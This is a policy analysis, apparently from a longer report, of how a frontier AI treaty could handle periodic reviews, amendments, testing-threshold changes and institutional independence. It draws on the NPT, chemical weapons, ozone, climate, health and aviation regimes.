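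The third failure came on 22 May 2026, after four weeks of talks in New York. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, had circulated his first draft early and went through four versions. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) compares the drafts and shows that, to get close to agreement, he removed criticism of countries that are expanding their arsenals and every reference to North Korea. By the last day only one paragraph was still in brackets, which mark disputed wording. It stated that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The Americans insisted on naming Iran, but Iran refused and objected that Viet had dropped an earlier passage condemning American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites.

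As president, Viet could have put the text to the conference and made someone block it in public. He decided not to, and told reporters that he wanted to stay neutral. *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, Elbahtimy's observer account of the final day, calls the choice of whether to force a public objection one of a president's most formidable levers, because no delegation wants to be seen as the only spoiler. The 2026 report failed because the president expected a veto, although nobody formally cast one.

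Observers disagree about why the conferences deadlocked. In *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, Goodman (2026) argues that each of the three deadlocked over a single regional issue, and that future conferences should not focus on such issues. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the nuclear powers' reluctance to discuss disarmament seriously, and The Ploughshares Monitor's *2022 NPT Review Conference fails to deliver* (2022) describes deep rifts from the first day of the previous conference. Both explanations have some support. Viet dropped several regional disputes, and this nearly produced an agreement. But Elbahtimy reports that by then many of the treaty's traditional supporters no longer cared much whether the conference adopted the text.

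An AI review could stall in the same way over one accident. If the American delegation rejected a sentence about an American company's model, the other parties might lose forty pages they had agreed on. The parties could reduce this risk by putting findings about particular countries in a separate document, so that a dispute over one country would hold up only that document.

The treaty remained in force after all three failures. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, pointed out after the 2026 conference that the treaty's legal obligations still apply. Earlier decisions also stand, but Kimball noted in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (2026) that the parties lost the chance to renew their support for the decisions of 1995, 2000 and 2010, which the draft would have reaffirmed. The dates of the next conference are also settled, because delegates adopted them on the last morning,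 before the talks collapsed.

The plan to improve the reviews themselves was not adopted. Under earlier drafts, the nuclear-armed parties would have presented reports on their own conduct in every review cycle and discussed them with the other parties. The final draft reduced this to a private session in the next cycle only. The United States, supported by Japan, then proposed adopting the section on reviews as a separate decision. Russia and China refused to separate it from the package, so it failed along with the rest. Negotiators of an AI treaty should settle procedure first and keep it out of any package.

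Some diplomats and analysts had argued beforehand that a final document was unnecessary because the treaty's daily work would continue without one. Elbahtimy thinks this is self-deception, since a treaty depends on governments' continuing political support as well as on its text. The loss of that support is hard to measure, but an AI treaty would lose more from a failed review than the NPT does, because a limit on training compute goes out of date, unlike the NPT's central promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. The next NPT conference is in 2031, so at least 21 years will pass between agreed outcomes. The Netherlands and other states proposed holding it in 2030 but could not get consensus for that either.

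### Work that continued after a failed review

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a large permanent organisation in The Hague. Before each review conference, its staff publish an account of how the convention has worked since the previous conference, and its Scientific Advisory Board reports on developments in science and technology. The 2018 and 2023 conferences both ended without an agreed report, largely because of disputes over chemical attacks in Syria. The staff's and scientists' papers stayed public because governments had no power to withdraw them when the talks failed.

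The convention's other work continued after both failures. In November 2019, a year after the first, the parties agreed to add the Novichok nerve agents to the list of the most strictly controlled chemicals. In July 2023, two months after the second, the United States destroyed the last chemical weapons that any party had declared. Neither step needed the review conference, because the parties also meet every year and the inspectors have a permanent mandate. If an AI treaty also had a yearly conference, the parties could use it to take up the least controversial findings of a failed review the following year.

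The parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention adopt review reports by consensus partly out of habit. The convention lets a two-thirds majority decide matters of substance when consensus fails, but the parties have not adopted a review report by vote. A majority could have done so in 2018 or 2023 over the objections of Russia and Syria. The report would have been clearer, but the governments it criticised could have dismissed it as their opponents' opinion.

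### Publishing the findings first

Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, governments do not negotiate over the experts' findings. The parties must assess the treaty's controls on ozone-depleting chemicals at least every four years. At least a year before each assessment, they convene panels of experts, who have a year to report. There are now three panels, covering atmospheric science, environmental effects, and technology and economics. The Ozone Secretariat in Nairobi sends their reports to the parties, who use them when deciding whether to tighten the controls. Governments have some influence over the agenda because they can ask the panels questions, but they do not approve the answers.

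In 2018 the science panel reported that emissions of CFC-11, a gas the protocol had banned, had been rising unexpectedly since about 2012. Governments had reported almost no production. Other researchers later traced much of the increase to eastern China, the Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and emissions soon fell sharply. If the panel's report had needed consensus, China could have insisted on more research before publication. An AI panel would be just as free to publish but would have much less evidence to draw on, because the ozone scientists could measure the gas in the air without any government's permission.

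The first global stocktake under the Paris Agreement on climate change made a similar separation within a single review. Experts and delegates discussed the evidence in three rounds of technical meetings from June 2022 to June 2023. Two co-facilitators, one from South Africa and one from the United States, then wrote a report with the secretariat's help and published it in September 2023. Governments could not edit its 17 key findings. Ministers negotiated the political decision three months later at the Dubai climate summit.

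The two texts differ on the most disputed point. The technical report found that reaching net zero required phasing out all unabated fossil fuels, meaning those burned without capturing the carbon. The governments called for "transitioning away from fossil fuels in energy systems". Because the report's finding was already public, anyone could compare it with the wording the governments chose.

Much also depends on the chair at the political stage. Climate conferences work by consensus, yet in Dubai the president declared the decision adopted while delegates from the small island states, who had complaints about the text, were still outside the hall. Viet would not ask the NPT parties whether they agreed.

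An AI treaty could copy the stocktake's timetable fairly easily. The stocktake's main limitation is that it judges only the parties' collective progress, which made it easier for governments to accept the separate technical report. With AI, this limitation would protect governments less, because most frontier developers are in the United States or China, and a finding about "some developers" would leave little doubt about which governments were responsible.

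### Approval line by line

Governments are much more involved in the work of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Its scientists write a short summary for policymakers and a full report that can run to thousands of pages. Government delegates must approve the summary line by line, by consensus. The scientists attend and can reject wording that contradicts their chapters, which governments accept as a whole without rewriting.

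Governments can still remove accurate material from the summary. In 2014 they took out figures showing emissions by country income group, because some feared others would use the figures against them in climate negotiations. The material stayed in the full report, which far fewer people read.

A government that has approved every line of a summary cannot easily call it biased later, which is useful in a field where ministers would otherwise dispute the science at each meeting. Line-by-line approval is also slow. Sessions regularly run over time, and a full round of IPCC reports takes five to seven years. AI researchers could not wait that long, and delegates would probably spend days on any sentence that described what a particular company's model had done.

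Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) suggested a faster rule in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, when the UN was still designing its panel. Experts would write an annual report, and a council of 40 governments would review it. A government that disagreed could add a dissenting footnote, but changing the text would take a two-thirds majority, or 27 votes if all 40 voted, so no single government could delete a finding. The footnote is the best part of the proposal because a government would have to put its objection in writing instead of quietly getting a sentence removed.

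The council would also have to approve the report as a whole, by a two-thirds vote if it could not reach consensus, so 14 governments acting together could block approval. They could not keep all its contents secret, because Morse and colleagues would have the experts' working groups publish their own reports twice a year as preliminary drafts, before the council voted. The UN chose a different design, in which governments do not vote on its scientific panel's reports.

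### The UN's Global Dialogue

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance avoids vetoes because governments do not adopt anything at its sessions. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), it meets once a year for up to two days and does not cover military AI. Two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, choose the main topics and write a summary. The United Nations' *FAQ* describes the summary as the co-chairs' own observations and the Dialogue as "not a negotiating forum". Officials from the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and two UN offices serve as a joint secretariat.

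Eight months of consultations before the first session, held in Geneva in July 2026, drew 1,532 written submissions. That is too many for anyone to read closely, so whoever sorts them has considerable influence over what the co-chairs notice.

The co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, reported four very general areas of "emerging convergence": AI offers benefits as well as risks, many countries lack the means to develop or govern it, human rights need protection, and no government or company can govern AI alone. The last area, as published in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, includes a need to "identify areas of possible convergence", which suggests that the co-chairs had not found many.

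Even the point about human rights may overstate the agreement. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) examined governments' statements and found no reference to human rights in those of Türkiye, Japan, or the Group of 77 and China, which speaks for most developing countries. The EU, Australia and Uruguay referred to them explicitly. If the co-chairs had needed consensus, they might have had to leave the subject out of their summary. They were free to include it, but readers cannot tell from the summary which governments would accept it as a commitment.

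Outside groups cannot insist on anything either. According to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*, civil society organisations asked the co-chairs to include red lines, such as bans on biometric mass surveillance and on AI that increases the threat from biological or nuclear weapons. But none of the four areas of convergence mentions a ban.

The next session, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, will come closer to negotiation. Its co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must also consult governments to "agree on common understandings" about priorities for AI governance. These understandings will contribute to the review of the Global Digital Compact at a high-level meeting during the General Assembly session that opens in September 2027. The resolution does not set a voting rule for the consultations. If the co-chairs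 seek consensus, as UN practice suggests, a single government could weaken or block the understandings.

The Compact is not a treaty, but its review will have many of the same stages as a treaty review. The Compact's section on follow-up and review requires the Secretary-General to write a progress report, which governments will use as the basis for their discussion. Governments have already added to the agenda through the outcome document of a separate UN meeting on the information society, which encouraged them to consider at the review how well the two processes fit together, according to IISD's *UNGA adopts outcome of high level meeting on WSIS+20*. The General Assembly may also use the review to decide whether the Dialogue and the scientific panel continue. The co-chairs therefore have a reason to avoid offending governments a few months before that decision.

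Some researchers want more from the Dialogue. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, proposed a roadmap with annexes that governments could negotiate and implement, including a common framework for evaluating frontier models. In November the centre's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) suggested that the new co-chairs use the scientific panel's work to guide their consultations. The co-chairs could do this without a new mandate. Negotiating a roadmap would be harder, because two days a year is too little time to write one and the Dialogue has no power to adopt it.

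### How long should the parties wait?

Most reviews of older treaties come every four or five years, and under MIRI's first draft of an AI treaty they would come every three. One way to judge these intervals is by how quickly AI has become able to do longer tasks. METR, a Californian research organisation, measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to do it, and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Recent progress looks faster, and Anthropic put the doubling time at roughly four months in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026).

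If a quantity doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) in *t* months. If it doubles every four months, it doubles nine times in three years and grows by a factor of 2⁹, or 512.

| Time between reviews | Growth if it doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 8 times | about 3 times |
| 3 years | 512 times | about 35 times |
| 5 years | 32,768 times | about 380 times |

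Suppose that when the parties meet, models can complete tasks that take a person one hour. At the faster rate, models could complete tasks that take a person 512 hours, or about 13 weeks of full-time work, by the next review three years later. At the slower rate, they could complete tasks that take 35 hours, or most of a work week. Rules written for the earlier models could be badly out of date at either rate.

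This is an illustration, not a forecast. Progress could slow down, and METR's tasks come mostly from software and related technical work. METR also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so nobody could use them to confirm that a model had reached 512 hours. Danger also doesn't increase in proportion to how long a model can work.

If progress continued at the faster rate, a background paper finished eight months before a conference would also be two doublings old by the opening day. But a full review every year would exhaust small delegations and leave governments little time to carry out the last set of changes. A more practical schedule would be a technical report and a short conference every year, with a full review of the treaty's text every third year.

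Governments could also call a meeting in response to an event. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a third of the parties can demand a special session. They held one in June 2018, three months after the Novichok attack in Salisbury, England, and voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation's staff identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria. The scheduled review that November achieved less, and the new power was one of the things governments argued about there. Parties to other treaties have been slower to meet. The parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety held their extraordinary meeting on Fukushima in August 2012, 17 months after the accident. An AI treaty should therefore set a deadline for holding the meeting as well as the conditions for calling it.

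Capability thresholds, the trigger in the Call for Control, have the advantage of adjusting to the speed of progress. If the parties agreed to meet whenever the length of tasks that models can complete had grown eightfold, they would meet after 12 months at the faster rate and after 21 at the slower one. But someone must decide that a model has crossed the threshold, and if the parties had to do so by consensus, the developer's government could block the meeting.

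The treaty could instead require the head of the secretariat to call a meeting within 30 days if two recognised testing institutes reported that a model had crossed a threshold, or if a third of the parties asked for a meeting. A false alarm would take up a few days of the delegates' time. The parties would still need a fixed date for the ordinary review, because the institutes could miss a model that its developer used only internally.

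## Putting approved amendments into effect

The parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention added the Novichok nerve agents to their list of controlled chemicals in November 2019, but the new list did not become binding until 7 June 2020. The United States added the chemicals to its own regulations on 7 January 2021, as the Federal Register's *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations and the Export Administration Regulations* (2021) records.

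People often confuse adoption, entry into force and application in national law. Adoption is the parties' decision to approve a text. Entry into force is when the text starts to bind governments. Application in national law begins when a government's own rules require companies and officials to act differently. For seven months, the new list bound the United States, but US chemical weapons regulations did not include the new chemicals. The gap did little harm because few if any American companies made them. In seven months, an AI developer could release a model that the treaty required it to test first.

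### Four ways to bind the parties

Under Article 40 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, the 1969 agreement on how treaties work, an amendment by default binds only the parties that accept it. The old text continues to apply between a party that has accepted the amendment and one that has not. A country that joins the treaty after it is amended is normally bound by the new version, but must still follow the old one in its dealings with parties that never accepted the change.

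Many treaties replace this default. Under some, an amendment enters into force once two thirds of the parties have ratified it, and it then binds the parties that ratified it. The Council of Europe's AI convention requires every party to accept an amendment before it enters into force.

The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer has a faster method, called an adjustment, for tightening limits on chemicals it already controls. The parties first try to reach consensus. If they can't, two thirds of those voting can decide, provided they include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. The adjustment binds every party six months after the UN formally circulates it, without ratification. In 2007 the parties used this method to bring forward the phase-out of one group of chemicals by ten years.

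Under Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention, changes to the list of chemicals can take effect without a vote. The head of the treaty organisation evaluates the proposal within 60 days, and the organisation's Executive Council, a committee of governments, makes a recommendation within 90. If the Council recommends adoption and no party objects in the next 90 days, the change is approved. If any party objects, the proposal goes to the next conference, which can adopt it by a two-thirds majority if consensus fails. Either way, the change normally binds every party 180 days after the organisation notifies them. An ordinary amendment is much harder to pass, because one negative vote defeats it and every state that voted in favour must then ratify it.

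The fourth method is tacit acceptance with an individual right to reject. A change binds everyone except the parties that object before the deadline.

Suppose an AI treaty has 60 parties and its conference adopts a lower threshold for testing models. The table shows how the result depends on the procedure.

| Procedure | What it takes | Who must follow the new threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Ratification by two thirds | 40 acceptances | Nobody after 39 acceptances. After 40, those 40 parties, while 20 stay under the old rule |
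| Tacit acceptance with a right to reject | The deadline passes | Every party that has not objected, so 57 if three object |
| Chemical weapons procedure | No objection in 90 days, or else a conference decision | All 60 |
| Montreal adjustment | Consensus, or two thirds of those voting with a majority in both groups | All 60 |

Governments that don't reply can affect the outcome as much as those that object. If 37 of 60 parties favour the new threshold, three oppose it and 20 never reply, a rule requiring ratification by two thirds keeps the amendment from taking effect, because 40 parties must ratify. Under tacit acceptance, the amendment would bind the 57 parties that did not object.

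The procedure therefore also determines which governments the oversight body must help. If parties have to ratify an amendment, the staff will spend much of their time explaining it to the ministries and parliaments of the 20 parties that have not replied. Under tacit acceptance, the staff should contact those governments before the deadline, because some may otherwise become bound by a new duty without noticing. If an amendment binds every party, the staff must also help governments that voted against it.

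The Montreal Protocol's rule, which requires a majority in each of two groups of countries as well as two-thirds of all votes, might suit AI better than a two-thirds vote alone. The groups could be countries with frontier developers and countries without any. If only four of the 60 parties had developers, a new threshold would need the support of three of them. The other 56 could not impose it alone, and no single government could veto it.

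### The 2019 chemical additions

On 16 October 2018, seven months after the Novichok attack in Salisbury, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of nerve agents. The Canada Treaty Series' *Amendments to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* (2023) reproduces the decision that followed. The Executive Council recommended the proposal in January 2019, but one party objected within the 90 days, so the proposal had to wait for the November conference.

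Russia's own proposal also went to the conference after an objection. Russian officials then held talks with the three other governments, with staff from the treaty organisation taking part, and submitted a modified version that took account of the Director-General's evaluation. The conference approved both proposals without a vote. TribLive's *Chemical weapons watchdog adds Novichok to banned list* reports that Fernando Arias, the Director-General, called the change the first update of the chemicals annex in the treaty's history.

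If nobody had objected to the first proposal, it could have come into force in October 2019, about eight months earlier than it did. The whole process took 600 days.

The staff of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) acted quickly after the parties decided, notifying governments 13 days later, and governments did not have to file anything in reply, as CBW Events noted. On 23 December the staff issued the official version of the new list as one consolidated text (OPCW, 2019). Detailed instructions followed in January. In June 2020 the staff added chemical structures and registry numbers to help in applying the change (OPCW, 2020).

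The January instructions, OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020), divided laboratories and plants into four cases, depending on whether the government had already declared the site and whether the site already worked with the new chemicals. A government with an active but undeclared site had until 2 October 2020 to declare it if the work was to continue in 2021. The staff offered technical help to governments reviewing their laws. They also explained that inspectors would record any work a government should have declared, ask for a corrected declaration and, if the work was already over, keep the file open until the correction arrived.

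Governments applied the change at different speeds. India's chemicals ministry published a notice on 13 May 2020 that took effect on 7 June, the day the change became binding, according to Enviliance's *India publishes notification to add toxic chemicals* (2020). The United States was slower, which is odd because the Commerce Department had asked companies about the likely effects in August 2019, before the change was adopted, and had received no comments.

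Canada's official record lists 5 February 2021 as the date the changes came into force for Canada. That conflicts with Article XV, under which they bound every party on 7 June 2020. The later date may be when Canada finished updating its own rules, but the record gives no reason for the difference. A company that relied on the national record could have had the date wrong by eight months, which is a good reason for the oversight body to keep the authoritative list of dates.

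### A right to reject

The World Health Organization's International Health Regulations set out how countries must detect and report outbreaks. Governments adopted amendments on 1 June 2024 and had until 19 July 2025 to reject them or make reservations. The amendments became binding on 19 September 2025 for countries that did neither.

The United States rejected the whole package on 18 July, one day before the deadline. *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025), a press release from the American health department (HHS), wrongly claimed that the amendments would let the WHO order lockdowns, which it can only recommend. But the release was right that the American decision to leave the WHO was not enough to keep the amendments from becoming binding. The withdrawal took effect only on 22 January 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Constitution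 of the World Health Organisation*.

A few other countries also rejected the amendments, mainly on grounds of national sovereignty. The South Centre (2025), an intergovernmental think tank for developing countries, considered these rejections misguided. It also contrasted the amendment procedure with the WHO's new Pandemic Agreement, which binds no country until enough countries have ratified it. The right to reject allowed most countries to move ahead without the United States. Doing so would work poorly for frontier AI, because so many of the leading developers are American.

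Tacit acceptance does not always avoid the need for a parliamentary vote. Ministers told the UK Parliament that Britain used the ten months to review the International Health Regulations amendments across government, then let them all take effect. Germany's constitution requires a law before such amendments can bind the country. The lower house had passed that law but the upper house still had to consent, according to the German Federal Ministry of Health's *Bundestag adopts amendment of the International Health Regulations*. The 90 days in MIRI's first draft treaty would be too short for a government in Germany's position. A better rule would let such a government request one fixed-length extension.

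The period for rejecting the health amendments began when the WHO notified governments, 110 days after adoption. The delay was partly due to aligning the text in six languages. The chemical weapons staff had sent their notice in only 13 days. An AI treaty should set a deadline for the secretariat to send this notice. Without one, a technical change meant to take six months could take nine.

Rejections also leave different versions of the rules in force for different states. Four states had rejected the 2022 health amendments, which shortened the period for objecting from 18 months to ten, so the longer period still applied to them when the 2024 package arrived. Somebody has to track which version applies to each state, and a small health or technology ministry is unlikely to do that for every other country.

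### The body's work after approval

Once the parties had approved an amendment, the staff of an oversight body would write guidance on what it requires, draft model laws that governments could adapt, and set a timetable. They would also arrange training and money for governments that needed them. They would keep a public record of which version of the treaty binds each party, check progress, and deal with governments that fell behind.

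The Montreal Protocol and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air transport, divide these tasks in different ways.

| Task | Montreal Protocol's Kigali Amendment | Civil aviation |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance | Ozone Secretariat and UN Environment Programme | ICAO manuals |
| Model laws | The environment programme publishes options for legislation | ICAO and the American regulator offer model regulations |
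| Timetable | The amendment sets dates for each group of countries | ICAO's Council sets dates for each new standard |
| Training and money | Multilateral Fund and its partner agencies | ICAO trains officials, but most states pay for their own regulators |
| Record of who is bound | The UN lists ratifications | ICAO circulates the exceptions that states have notified |
| Progress checks | Yearly data from governments | Safety audits |
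| Handling failure | Implementation Committee | Plans to fix faults, and public warnings about the most serious |

### The Kigali Amendment

In 2016 the parties to the Montreal Protocol adopted the Kigali Amendment, which limits hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). Manufacturers had put these gases in refrigerators and air conditioners to replace chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but HFCs are powerful greenhouse gases. The treaty did not already cover HFCs, so the parties could not use an adjustment, and the amendment binds only governments that ratify it. It came into force on 1 January 2019, and more than 160 parties have joined.

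Each party must first set up a licensing system for HFC imports and exports, normally within three months of the amendment binding it. Developing countries that were not ready could take until 2021. Without licences, a government whose country makes no HFCs has little idea how much its companies use. Customs officers' work was also harder because many HFCs shared one code in the international system for classifying goods. Separate codes took effect only in January 2022, three years after the amendment came into force. An AI oversight body should look for such problems in advance, for example by checking whether cloud companies' records contain the figure that a new rule depends on.

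Developed countries finance the Multilateral Fund, which covers the agreed extra costs of compliance in developing countries. It can pay for new factory machinery, and it supports small ozone offices in more than 140 countries. These offices probably matter as much as the machinery, because somebody in the ministry already knows the treaty when the rules change. The UN Environment Programme trains customs officers and runs regional networks where ozone officials can ask one another for advice.

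Countries sometimes change their national law before they ratify an amendment. In December 2020, the US Congress passed a law to reduce HFC use, almost two years before the Senate approved the Kigali Amendment. The staff of an AI body could likewise help a willing government apply a new rule before it ratifies the amendment.

When a government misses a target, the secretariat first asks it for an explanation. If the answer does not settle the matter, the case goes to the Implementation Committee, ten parties elected by the rest. A government can also report itself. The committee usually recommends a plan with dates, and the meeting of the parties decides what to do. It can offer help, issue a caution or suspend some of the country's treaty privileges.

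Russia used this procedure for CFCs, an earlier set of chemicals. In 1995 it admitted that it would miss the deadline for ending production. It agreed to a timetable, foreign donors helped pay to close the factories, and production stopped at the end of 2000, about five years late. A penalty alone would not have given Russia the money to close them. It is too early to judge Kigali in the same way, because most developing countries only had to freeze their HFC use in 2024 and will make their first cuts later.

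### Civil aviation

ICAO has a more flexible way to change its rules. Its Council, made up of 36 governments, can adopt a safety standard by a two-thirds vote. The standard takes effect unless a majority of ICAO's 193 members disapprove. The Council typically adopts standards in March. They take effect in July, and states must apply them from November. Amendments to the founding treaty take far longer because they require ratification. An amendment on responsibility for leased aircraft, adopted in 1980, did not enter into force until 1997.

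A state that does not follow a standard must notify ICAO of the difference between its own rule and the international one. ICAO tells the other governments, so foreign airlines and regulators know what to expect. The state remains in the system and keeps its other obligations. This is better than a simple right to reject, because the state must explain how its rule differs and can remove the difference later.

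A government may fail to report that its rules differ from ICAO's standards, sometimes because it hasn't noticed that they are out of date. ICAO has therefore audited states' safety systems since 1999. Auditors check whether a country has the necessary laws, enough qualified inspectors and a way to make airlines correct faults. They express the result as a percentage. The world average has been a little under 70 per cent in recent years, so the standards are not being fully applied even though nearly every country belongs to ICAO.

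Thailand shows what an audit can achieve. Auditors found in early 2015 that its regulator was not checking airlines properly before certifying them. ICAO published a warning that June. Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights, and the Thai government created a new regulator, which put the airlines through certification again. ICAO lifted the warning in October 2017. ICAO imposed no penalty, so much of the pressure came from other governments that controlled landing rights.

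It is harder to show that audits have made flying safer overall. The scores measure how well governments supervise airlines, and accident rates were already falling because of better aircraft and training. But most governments' main job under an AI treaty would also be supervision, so similar audits would be worth having anyway.

### Lowering an AI testing threshold

Suppose the 60-party AI treaty requires companies to test any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP before releasing it. On 1 March 2029 the conference lowers the limit to 10²⁴ by a technical change. The secretariat notifies the parties that day, and the new limit takes effect 180 days later, on 28 August.

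The staff's first job would be to find out which models the change affected. They could sort them as the OPCW sorted chemical sites.

| The model on 28 August | What the rules could require |
|---|---|
| Already on sale | Register it within 30 days and test it by a fixed date, with sales continuing unless the test finds a serious danger |
| Finished but not released | Test it before release |
| Still in training | Declare it once training passes 10²⁴ FLOP, and test it before release |
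| Only planned | Follow the new rule in full |

When the conference adopts a technical change, it should include the deadlines for models already on sale. Otherwise the staff would have to choose a date themselves, because the treaty does not give one.

A timetable also has to allow for the number of qualified testers. Suppose the lower limit brings in 30 models already on sale, and a team needs three weeks to test each one. Two teams would need 45 weeks. Four teams would need 24 weeks, which fits within the 180 days only if they start almost immediately. Without the extra teams, governments would have to leave untested models on the market or withdraw them because the regulator had no time to test them.

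The model law could save the most time. If a country's statute contains the figure 10²⁵, parliament must pass a new statute to change it. If the statute lets a minister update the figure after a decision by the treaty conference, one notice may be enough, as it was for India's chemicals ministry. Parliaments that are reluctant to give a minister that power could reserve the right to cancel the notice within, say, 60 days.

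Help would go mainly to the governments with models to test, because training all 60 parties to do the same work would waste money. Perhaps five of them would have developers whose models fall in the new range, and their regulators would need testers, secure computers and agreed methods. The others might need only an official who can check whether a model sold in their country has passed its test elsewhere.

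If the treaty allowed rejection and three parties objected, the public record would have to show at least the dates when each country accepted or rejected the new limit, when the limit began to bind it, and when its own law changed. A company based in one of the objecting countries could still have to test a model before selling it in the other 57, if their laws covered imported models, but it could skip the test for models it used only at home.

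The staff could check progress halfway through the 180 days, when governments would still have time to fix problems. They would ask each of the five governments whether its law was ready and how many testers it had hired. After August, they could check the registered models against cloud providers' records. If a government had fallen behind because it could not find testers, the staff could arrange to borrow some from another country. If it had testers but refused to use them, the staff should send the case and the facts to the conference.

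### When guidance becomes a new rule

Guidance can change what governments have to do, even when it is meant only to explain the rules. The Chemical Weapons Convention sets no deadline for declaring a site that was already active when the list of chemicals changed. OPCW staff chose 2 October 2020 because governments had to declare their plans for 2021 by then. For sites already declared, the convention requires 180 days' notice before certain changes, which could have meant stopping work. The staff said they would accept notice sent by 2 October, with work continuing in the meantime.

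Both decisions were sensible, and the first stayed close to the text. But the second relaxed a requirement that governments had ratified, and officials who can do that can also tighten requirements.

Guidance on an AI threshold could have larger effects. Companies often train a finished model further for a special purpose. If the annex does not specify whether this extra training counts towards the 10²⁴ limit, the secretariat could bring dozens more models under the rule by issuing a note that it does. Another note could define "release" to include use by a company's own staff, which would extend the rule from products to research.

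To tell whether guidance explains an existing duty or creates a new one, it helps to ask whether a government could ignore the guidance and still comply with the treaty. If the staff recommend one method for calculating FLOP but accept any other reliable method, they are explaining a duty. They are creating a new one if they accept only their own method and it covers models that a reasonable reading of the treaty would leave out.

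International courts may not treat guidance as binding. In a 2014 case about Japanese whaling, the International Court of Justice found that resolutions of the International Whaling Commission could not settle the meaning of the whaling treaty when Japan had not supported them. The court still expected Japan to give the commission's recommendations due regard. But few disputes about technical guidance will reach a court, and a company may follow the secretariat's interpretation because its regulator does.

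MIRI's first draft treaty would avoid some of this uncertainty by letting staff and a small council change definitions openly, but most parties would have no say. Under a more acceptable arrangement, the secretariat could issue guidance immediately but would have to publish its reasons. Any party could ask the next conference to overrule the guidance. Guidance that widened a duty would expire after that conference unless the parties adopted it as a technical change, while ordinary explanations would stay in force. Disputes would still arise over whether particular guidance widened a duty, but the parties would settle them.

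### Guterres's proposed fund

Many governments could not carry out even clear guidance without help. Guterres set the three-billion-dollar target for his proposed Global Fund on AI at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. In remarks published by the United Nations, he said the money would build basic capacity in developing countries: skills, data, affordable computing power and "inclusive ecosystems". According to UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026), his main concern was access to the technology.

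By the Bridgetown summit in November, Guterres was also presenting the fund as a way to make AI safer. UA.News' *UN Secretary-General Guterres calls for discussing global AI safety rules* reported that he wanted countries to be able to test systems in local conditions. Vukosi Marivate, a member of the UN's scientific panel, explained there that models perform worse, and may be less safe, in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean Creoles. A laboratory in California or London could easily miss a fault that appears only in one of these languages. Radio Generation's *UN chief warns AI development is outpacing safety regulations* adds that the fund would help countries build institutions to oversee AI.

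These purposes would compete for the same money. If 130 developing countries shared three billion dollars equally, each would get about $23 million. That would buy about 740 Nvidia H100 chips at the 2025 price of roughly $31,000 each, with nothing left for a building or electricity. The same sum could pay a small team of regulators for many years. Governments will find chips more attractive, especially if their own companies are asking for them, so the fund would need a separate budget for oversight.

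Unlike the Multilateral Fund, Guterres's fund is also not tied to a treaty. The Multilateral Fund's officials can ask what an obligation will cost a country and pay the agreed extra amount. Without a frontier AI treaty, an AI fund would have no obligations to price. It could still begin with work that a future treaty would almost certainly require, such as incident response teams and tests in local languages.

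Some of the organisation for this already exists. WAM reported that a UN-supported network for AI capacity-building has 27 centres in five regions. Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund*, which covered an earlier speech by Guterres, reported that more than 20 countries, including China, had already nominated centres. The centres could share testers and train officials from neighbouring countries, much as the regional ozone networks do. A country with no AI developers may need an experienced tester for only three weeks a year, and borrowing one from a regional centre would be cheaper than employing one.

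## Independence from governments and companies

A government that dislikes a finding can attack the people who wrote it. It may claim that a rival state chose the experts or that a company pays them. Outsiders need facts they can check to judge whether an oversight body is independent, because almost every international body calls itself independent.

In *The Independence of International Organizations* (2006), Yoram Haftel and Alexander Thompson treat an organisation as independent to the extent that it can work without outside political influence, especially from states. They measure this by how members take decisions, whether a permanent staff has powers of its own, and whether a third party such as a court settles disputes. They applied the measure to thirty regional integration agreements.

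The Council of Europe's AI convention would probably score low, since every party must accept an amendment and the treaty has no staff of its own. MIRI's first draft treaty would score much higher, because its council decides by majority and its secretariat can propose changes. But the measure relies on formal rules, which governments can ignore. It also captures little of companies' influence, and in AI a company might supply the experts and the test results, and later hire the inspectors.

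Five more specific questions would cover both kinds of influence.

| Question | Formal rule to look for | How practice can differ |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and can dismiss the head? | A fixed term, with dismissal only for proven misconduct | A powerful government demands a resignation |
| How does the body hire staff? | Open competition, and a ban on taking instructions from governments | Ministries and companies lend staff who expect to go back |
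| Who sets the agenda? | Staff or experts can take up a topic without permission | Experts avoid a topic that might cost the body its mandate |
| Who may alter a report? | The experts approve the final text | Officials ask for changes to drafts in private |
| Which interests must people declare? | Published declarations, and a rule on when someone must step aside | Nobody reads the forms |

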